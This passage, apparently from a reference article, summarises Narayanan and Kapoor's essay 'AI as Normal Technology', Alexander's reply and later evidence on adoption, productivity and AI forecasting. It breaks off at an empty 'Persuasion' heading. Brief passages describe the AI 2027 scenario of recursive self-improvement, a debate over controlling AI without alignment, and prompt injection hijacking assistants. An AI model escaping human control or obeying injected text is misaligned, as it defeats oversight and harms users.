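# "AI as Normal Technology": Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and the debate it prompted

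## What the essay says and how the debate unfolded

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on April 15, 2025, as part of a project on artificial intelligence and democratic freedoms. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy ends up using them. They think societies should treat AI much as they treated those technologies. They argue against the expectation that AI will soon become a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

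Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor was a doctoral candidate when the essay came out. They expect AI to change what most people do at work, on a scale they compare to the Industrial Revolution. Many readers knew them from *AI Snake Oil*, their 2024 book about AI products that do not work as advertised, and some mistook the essay for a repeat of the book's argument.

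Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain a tool that people can control for the foreseeable future, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They advise governments to proceed without drastic interventions and without waiting for technical breakthroughs. They present their prediction as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. Their analysis leaves out military AI. The world they describe already includes AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they say they do not know what will come after it.

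The essay itself has four parts:

- Part I argues that economic and social effects will be slow, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them each take their own time.
- Part II imagines a world with advanced AI in which people keep control, and in which much of their work consists of specifying and supervising what machines do.
- Part III examines accidents, arms races, misuse, systemic harms and misalignment (AI acting against the intentions of its developers or users), and argues that the remedies look different once one stops thinking of AI as humanlike.
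- Part IV recommends resilience, which means preparing society so that failures do less damage, over nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI.

### From a new method to a changed economy

The argument about speed depends on keeping four words apart. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Innovation is the making of products from those methods. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require new kinds of firms, habits and laws. In later talks Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption and a slower stage of adaptation. Slides that Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, presented at a World Bank conference follow computer programming through all four stages:

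| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of whether professionals work better with the tool | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
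| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan admits that the last row is speculative. If AI can one day write very large programs without serious flaws, it makes less sense for one company to sell the same program to millions of people. Each team could have its own, and software companies might lose their purpose. In his July 2026 version of the example, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that this stage takes decades and had not really begun even in programming, where people adopted AI early.

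A leap in the first row therefore need not produce a leap in the last. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so a society has many chances to shape them after a laboratory develops the technology. Developers also learn from how people use a product and then improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this feedback is slow where mistakes have serious consequences.

### AI 2027 and the exchange that followed

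About two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project, a California research group, had published a very different account. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Each generation helps to build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence soon follows. Ethan Zuckerman, summarising the scenario in Prospect (*Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, 2025), also mentions an arms race between the United States and China, with corporate espionage and a military build-up. Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, lists the scenario's five authors as Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The title year was earlier than their own central estimates. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything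 top humans can was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031.

The timing was a coincidence, since a Knight Institute symposium had set the essay's date. Commentators still paired the two documents, and members of the two teams debated each other in public several times.

Alexander wrote the fullest reply in the summer of 2025, published as the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputed six theses:

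- that advanced AI will spread slowly;
- that strict speed limits govern AI progress;
- that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible;
- that control, meaning outside limits and oversight, is enough without alignment, meaning AI that acts as its developers or users intend;
- that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority;
- that distant risks need no preparation.

Alexander's main objection to the four-stage chain is that the boldest users set the pace, not hospitals and courts. An AI company can use its own new model immediately, without waiting for regulators or reluctant customers. He argued that if recursive self-improvement starts there, the resulting systems could help remove the other barriers. He expected the process to begin within two to ten years.

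Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded on September 9 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They did not answer point by point, but wrote that Alexander had mostly talked past them. His argument centered on recursive self-improvement, which they considered marginal because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. In the same post, they renamed their newsletter, previously *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay and announced a book that they planned to complete in late 2026 and publish in 2027. The newsletter's overview of its essays, which runs to August 2026, still describes the book as a work in progress.

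On November 12, 2025, the two camps published a joint piece on the views they shared, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The co-authors included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought the group together and written the first draft. Narayanan presented the normal technology framework on July 9, 2026, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. On October 9, he discussed it with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in an episode of The Ezra Klein Show titled *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The title echoes a distinction from Part II of the essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should worry about an AI system's power to change its surroundings, however intelligent it is.

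### What the guide corrected

By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought many of the essay's admirers had misread it. Some took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that powerful technologies routinely have social effects that nobody foresees, and that AI was already having such effects. The spread of AI companions had surprised most observers, as had the mental-health crises that some people linked to flattering chatbots. Election manipulation by AI, which many had predicted, had not materialised. They also cited Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay about 2026 had been "eerily accurate" on the technology and largely wrong on its social effects, as he acknowledged. They argued that this unpredictability makes AI harder to govern, and it is one of their reasons for preferring resilience to plans built on forecasts.

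Some readers also mistakenly took the essay to mean that AI's effects would be slow because its capabilities would stop improving. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge strange, since they had argued that the effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept rising fast. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day would therefore be evidence for or against their thesis. If anything, they saw GPT-5 as a success on their terms, because OpenAI had worked on making its product easier to use.

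That reply is fair, but if model releases cannot count either way, they have to find their evidence in how people and organisations actually use AI. In a footnote to the guide, though, the authors concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, so at least one kind of technical news would matter.

The guide also leaves it somewhat unclear how much Narayanan and Kapoor are claiming. They call their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim", because it is only that a long causal chain separates new capabilities from social effects. Most of their critics could accept that. The claim that this chain takes decades to unfold is much stronger and does not follow from the chain's existence. Most of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about this claim.

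### How much room there is between the two views

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay and *AI 2027* as rival worldviews with little middle ground. By a worldview they mean a set of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. Someone who takes half from each risks what they call an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". To illustrate the divide, they say the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think the answer depends on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. The other side sees this refusal as a gap in their theory. Alexander also called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic".

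This claim clearly has some merit, but it is too strong. Some of the best evidence against it is Narayanan and Kapoor's own statement, in the same guide, that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument because the two hardly overlap. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion, and the safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. Both, however, assume that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent or impossible.

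The journalist Derek Thompson takes roughly this mixed position. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with the essay about jobs but found the risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that many readers shared his view and explained why someone might accept their argument about jobs but not the one about risks. A firm has to reorganise itself to gain from AI, which is slow, but an attacker can do harm without reorganising. The four-stage chain is therefore a reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment but a much weaker reason to relax about misuse. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan need a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

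In the joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives (AI that does virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply), and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. They still disagree about whether such a system could come out of a laboratory within a few years or only out of a long period of use in the real world.

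A halfway position is harder to find on that question, and the talk of worldviews seems right here. But a reader who is unsure which side is correct can prepare for both without contradicting herself. There are also other views. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), also published by the Knight Institute, traces the superintelligence story to the science fiction of the 1990s and rejects the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

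### The quarrel over the word "normal"

Some of the sharpest objections to the title came from people who are not mainly worried about superintelligence. In June 2025 Prospect ran Zuckerman's article under a summary that called AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The guide's point about unforeseen effects answers part of this, since nobody in 1900 could have listed the consequences of the car. Thompson later argued more narrowly that AI systems develop abilities their makers did not anticipate. The guide's point is a weaker reply to this objection, because an electric motor does not develop such abilities.

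Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, objected on political grounds in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave on November 23 (Watters, 2026). She accepted that Narayanan and Kapoor were pushing back against exaggerated fears, but argued that the word "normal" implied that technology moves inevitably towards progress and the public only has to get used to it. Drawing on the historian David Noble, she said that corporate and military interests steer technical work, and that the language of progress protects this work from political scrutiny. She also asked what had changed since *AI Snake Oil*, and suggested that people might just have grown used to the fraud.

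Watters acknowledged that her reading of the essay might be ungenerous, and it is. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism in their opening paragraphs, and they expect AI to cause the harms, including inequality, that earlier technologies caused in capitalist societies. Her criticism is stronger against their policy advice. They want governments to promote AI's diffusion, and they discuss at length how fast it should spread and under what safeguards, but they say much less about whether a school or workplace might reasonably refuse it.

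Four days earlier, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel had defended the word "normal" in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology. He wrote that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", and he even found it boring. This lends the essay some support, but Vinsel uses "normal" in the everyday sense that Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected.

A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell thought the ambiguity might be useful, and expected the phrase to cause "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor have been less positive about it. They wrote in the guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, but that it would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception to history. Ten months later, in Seoul, Narayanan was still explaining to AI researchers that "normal" did not put AI in the same class as a hammer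 or a toothbrush.

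## How quickly AI spreads through work and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on history, especially the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, with belts and gears carrying its power to every machine. When electricity became available, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but changed nothing else, and gained very little. Their essay cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics until almost four decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

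Electric power can go wherever a wire can, and the gains came when owners used this to arrange machines in the order of production. Firms also needed new ways of training, hiring and supervising workers, and they had to work all this out by trial and error. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared the first electric factories to today's hope that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will be "drop-in" replacements for employees.

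The comparison with factory electrification is useful, but AI may take less than 40 years to spread. Part of the delay in factories was physical, since few owners will tear up a working plant. An office can change how it handles invoices without rebuilding anything. Computers and the internet are closer precedents, but by the essay's account they also took several decades to spread.

### Where mistakes are costly

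Caution slows AI's spread further when errors can hurt people. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of why organizations adopt AI slowly is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the model was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made, which is too late for a useful warning. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that complex models are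 hard to check in advance and that hospitals, regulators and courts will keep adopting them slowly. But hospitals were already using the tool when its failures came to light, so it is also an example of AI being adopted before it had been adequately tested.

Self-driving cars illustrate a different delay. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows harder driving, which yields better data for improving the software. That process took more than two decades because it happened on real roads, and safety limited how much the driving could expand with each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect milder versions of the problem in customer service or travel booking, where errors do less harm but are still annoying enough that people won't want an agent to learn by making them.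 Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

### Why test scores say little about work

If this is right, rapidly rising benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic change. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and much less of what lawyers do for clients. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade because it has a right answer, but automating it would change the profession far less than automating the preparation of court filings, which has no such answer. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. They prefer "uplift" studies, in which professionals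 do realistic work with and without the tool. When they wrote the essay, such studies generally found modest benefits.

Reliability is a large part of what benchmarks leave out. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks. It might always succeed on the same 70%, in which case a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for unattended work. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper from that team, borrows four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering. They cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes in its surroundings, knows when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair. Across roughly two years of models, accuracy shot up while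 reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. (The team measured this on two benchmarks, so its own doubts about benchmarks apply here too.)

Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that agents could now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, and argued that benchmarks cannot realistically test tasks that long.

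### How many working hours AI reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that AI was spreading slowly is an estimate of how much people used it and how much it raised productivity. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each gain is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate assumes that people produce 25% more per hour when they use AI.

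These numbers were already somewhat old when the essay came out. In February 2025, the economists behind the survey had put the gain for the whole workforce at 1.1% (Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*). According to Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025), they also estimated that workers were 33% more productive in each hour of use. Their newest figures appear in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. AI assisted 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Redoing the sum gives this:

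| Estimate | Share of work hours | Extra output per hour of use | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low | 0.5% | 25% | 0.125% |
| August 2024, high | 3.5% | 25% | 0.875% |
| Mid-2026, essay's rate | 6.3% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Mid-2026, newer rate | 6.3% | 33% | 2.1% |

The gain is now roughly twice the top of the essay's range, although the older range is not strictly comparable. Workers' reports of time saved suggest a similar gain, at 2.2% of all hours, up from 1.6% in late 2024.

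According to those reports, in mid-2026 people did in 6.3 hours with AI what would otherwise have taken 8.5, a gain of 35%. The same calculation for late 2024 gives 39%. So AI's contribution grew because people used it more, while each hour of use yielded no more than before, even though the models had improved enormously. Newer users may get less out of AI than the early enthusiasts did, which would hide some improvement.

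These estimates all depend on people's guesses about their own time, and some of the time they save may go into longer breaks. The survey also misses almost all the work an agent does overnight, because it counts only the hours in which a person works with AI, and this omission matters more each year.

### Alexander's case for a faster spread

Scott Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, thought Narayanan and Kapoor were judging AI's spread by the wrong tools. He considered sepsis predictors, which needed committees, contracts and training sessions, relics of the 2010s. A chatbot needs none of that, because a doctor can use it without any decision by the hospital. Alexander, who is a doctor, said he and many colleagues typed in treatment plans and asked whether anything looked wrong. He cited figures, now dated, showing that 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical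 decisions and that lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He thought AI spread this fast because it is general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

He also doubted that users are as cautious as the essay implies. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. After its owner briefly took it down, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

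Alexander also did not accept hours of use as a measure of importance. People spend only minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a related point in an April 2025 exchange with Narayanan (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). She said that AI can't replace every job until the most cautious adopters use it, but that the first explosive consequences could come sooner, especially if the use is illegitimate. This seems right about danger but is less convincing about the economy, because national productivity is an average, and a bold minority changes it only in proportion to its share of the work. A laboratory whose AI speeds up AI research would be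 the exception.

Alexander separately argued that self-driving cars took two decades to develop, probably because current AI needs far more data than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He thought this gap might not last, and he saw no reason why AI's data efficiency should stop at the human level.

He is right that future systems need not learn as slowly as past ones. But a developer also has to establish that a car is safe, and rare failures only show up over a great many miles. We let teenagers drive after a short test partly because we know roughly what mistakes they make. More efficient learning would shorten a car's training much more than its safety checks.

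### The "surreal debate" about diffusion

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* responds to the adoption figures in the section "The surreal debate about the speed of diffusion". Narayanan and Kapoor's main point is that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

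Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, many of them to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below Alexander's 76%, which suggests that the surveys asked about quite different things. Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users.

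The reply works well against the chart and the loose use of surveys, but the "thinking" models are a weaker example. By the guide's own account, their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Much of the barrier was therefore having to pick the model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that step with one product update. Narayanan and Kapoor promised a fuller analysis of diffusion in the guide, but had not listed one among their main essays by August 2026.

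### The evidence from 2026

Many of the headline figures measure access, or whether someone uses AI at all. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In February the figures were 50% and 13%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). According to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. By these measures, AI has spread widely in four years and is still spreading, though not quickly.

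Measures of how intensively people use AI fit the essay better. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on the same survey as the work-hours figures, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Medical secretaries use AI at a rate of 17%, compared with 61% in a forecast based on their tasks, and the economists suspect that privacy rules and the consequences of errors explain the gap. But laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it at about twice the predicted rate. Where people can decide how to work, they often find uses that nobody planned, much as Alexander said of doctors.

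Programming is the hardest test for Narayanan and Kapoor, because coding agents are very capable, face few regulations and have been adopted quickly. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, they cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan (2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, attributes the study to Demirer, Musolff and Yang and adds that downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up the writing, which was often less than half of the work.

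Their explanation is plausible, but 30% more releases within a few years is a large change for a whole profession. They also cite research by Federal Reserve economists, which found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Although this is far from mass layoffs, it suggests that AI is already affecting employment in the field.

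There is less evidence that AI has raised output across the economy. In the McKinsey survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range for the past two years, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The share of work hours saved by AI rose by about 0.4 percentage points over a year, based on the quarterly series in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* and the newer figure for mid-2026. Even if workers turned all of that time into extra output, it would explain only around a fifth of productivity growth.

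Alexander preferred to measure spending, since people pay for what they value, and this measure gives his side its strongest evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The history of electrification has no parallel to that growth. Revenue shows that some customers want a great deal of AI, but not whether they have reorganised their work around it or are getting their money's worth. A small group of very heavy users would produce both the rapid revenue growth and the shallow use seen in the averages.

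*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, and that its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. It also reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The essay looks right here about what sets the pace of adoption, since a regulator restricted where the cars can drive after an unusual situation, even though they are safer than people on average.

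### What would count against decades

Narayanan has named some evidence that would change his mind, mostly in his conversation with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, even if it was slow and expensive. He would also see it as evidence against his view if AI skills carried over from games and simulations to messy real tasks, or if a company developed a real-world ability almost entirely in the laboratory.

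Cotra proposed the most concrete test. She asked Narayanan what he would think if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said that this "would definitely be a big shift". He listed half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or web page hijacks the assistant. Overcoming them in one or two years, even for one application, would "significantly change" his evaluation, he said.

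With a few weeks of 2026 left, people use such assistants, but the assistants do not clearly pass. In *OpenClaw*, a Scientific American article on one of the best known, Béchard (2026) advised readers to treat it like a new employee, with "minimum permissions, clear rules and close supervision". KQED's *Should You Delegate the Drudgery to AI?*, a November broadcast, still treated the tools' readiness as an open question. Narayanan himself thought in July that an agent could have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without a person. A critic could fairly answer that coding agents meet his "even for one application" standard, since they went from novelty to everyday tool in about the time he allowed. But code, unlike a sent email, can be tested before it is used.

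The slow average pace of adoption in 2026 doesn't settle how quickly AI will spread, because a process that takes decades and one that doubles every few years can look alike at the start. The share of work hours involving AI would reach half in the mid-2050s if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year as it has since late 2024, but in about 2033 if it kept growing by the same percentage. By mid-2029, the share would be about 11% on the first path and 15% on the second, a gap that the survey should be able to detect.

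## Whether AI could outgrow human abilities by improving itself

The case for a slow spread of AI assumes that people will still do most of the adapting, so it would weaken if AI came to surpass them at almost everything. Narayanan and Kapoor take up this possibility in Part II of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They object to the familiar charts that rank species by intelligence along a single line and place future AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody can define intelligence across species well enough to measure it this way, and that it is the wrong thing to measure anyway.

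Narayanan and Kapoor think power over one's surroundings is what matters for society. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their ancestors had before technology, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so better AI makes people more powerful too. They therefore compare AI working alone with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

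Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a player paired with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real-world tasks resemble chess. Where superhuman speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the overall system. In many other fields, they expect chance to limit performance, and they think people are already close to that limit.

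Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tools is good, but it proves less than they need. People who can always defer to their AI should rarely do worse than the AI alone, so they will win or tie almost by definition. In chess, people with AI tie with AI alone, and the person contributes nothing. An employer in that position would have a strong reason to cut the job and save the salary. People might stay in charge, but only because laws or customs kept them there. Narayanan partly accepts this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he described a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and said that winning it would take policy and politics.

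### Work as specification and oversight

The essay's forecast about jobs depends on people using AI staying ahead of AI alone, so that they still have something to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that contribution to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. Factory work has already changed in this way. Machines took over most of the manual labour, and people now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Companies will be tempted to let AI run whole processes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth the savings.

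In the keynote, Narayanan compared the future office worker to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but decides where the load goes. He also noted that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted a decade ago that they would almost disappear within five years. His example of translators is weaker. He said their employment had stayed more or less stable, although AI had nearly matched them almost a decade earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, which had named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Translation matters here because AI has been good at it for so long.

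In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is a far bolder claim than the "very weak" one they described in the guide, and it holds only if strong AGI is a long way off. They agreed in the same statement that strong AGI would be better than people at moving to new tasks as machines took over the old ones, so specifying and supervising would be two more tasks for AI to take over.

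### The machine that cannot be larger than a person

Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. Their 2017 spoof, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, uses the standard objections to superintelligence to show that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One objection is that size is hard to define, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a hot-air balloon seems to have negative weight. Another is that a person standing on a train is larger than the train. Alexander argues that a jumbo jet is still plainly larger than a person, just as Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

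The joke is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, since a concept can be vague at the margins and clear at the extremes. Its point about the person on the train is also fair, because she adds almost nothing to the train's size. But Narayanan and Kapoor care most about who is driving, and a driver can control a train without adding much to its size.

Alexander also saw no reason why AI performance should stop at the human level, or even why there should be a single human level. He wrote that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did much better, and teams and software then improved on their results. Alexander argued that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters.

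In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had assumed the biological view of human ability that they reject. They had never thought the human level was fixed, and they expect better data, training and AI itself to raise it. The correction is fair, but if forecasters may use the best AI available and still count as human, AI can hardly beat them, and the prediction cannot fail. The essay avoids this problem by allowing the human teams only "simple automated tools".

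### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams. Alexander wrote in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He expected a decisive answer within two years. If AI reached the level of the best people and stayed there, Narayanan and Kapoor might be right about other skills too.

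The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the most direct test. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave 297 questions to 173 AI bots and 99 of the same questions to ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hid from the bots. It then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, usually by taking the median, did the same for the professionals, and scored one group against the other. A score of zero means that they did equally well. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The newest results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

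| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals | Significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual competitors are still human. In the summer tournament, four professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

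The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark, some months before November 2026, the date the institute had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. This evidence is weaker because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute has to adjust for differences between the questions that humans and models answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same complaint, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer. On some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026) reanalysed the scores of 527 entrants in August and found that none had reliably beaten that price, so an entrant could do well on those questions by copying it.

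None of these scores covers geopolitics alone. Metaculus mixed questions about elections with others about Tesla deliveries, health and sport. The Metaculus Cup is somewhat closer to a test of geopolitics, with about fifty questions such as who would win Nepal's elections and whether the United States would attack Iran. Two people finished ahead of the best bot in the spring cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer cup by August 20. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind.

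The prediction has held so far, since a draw is not meaningful outperformance. But the bots gained almost 20 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and two scores near zero aren't enough to tell whether they have reached a ceiling or will overtake the professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory requires a ceiling. If the bots are still level with the professionals in 2028, that will be good evidence for their theory.

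### Persuasion

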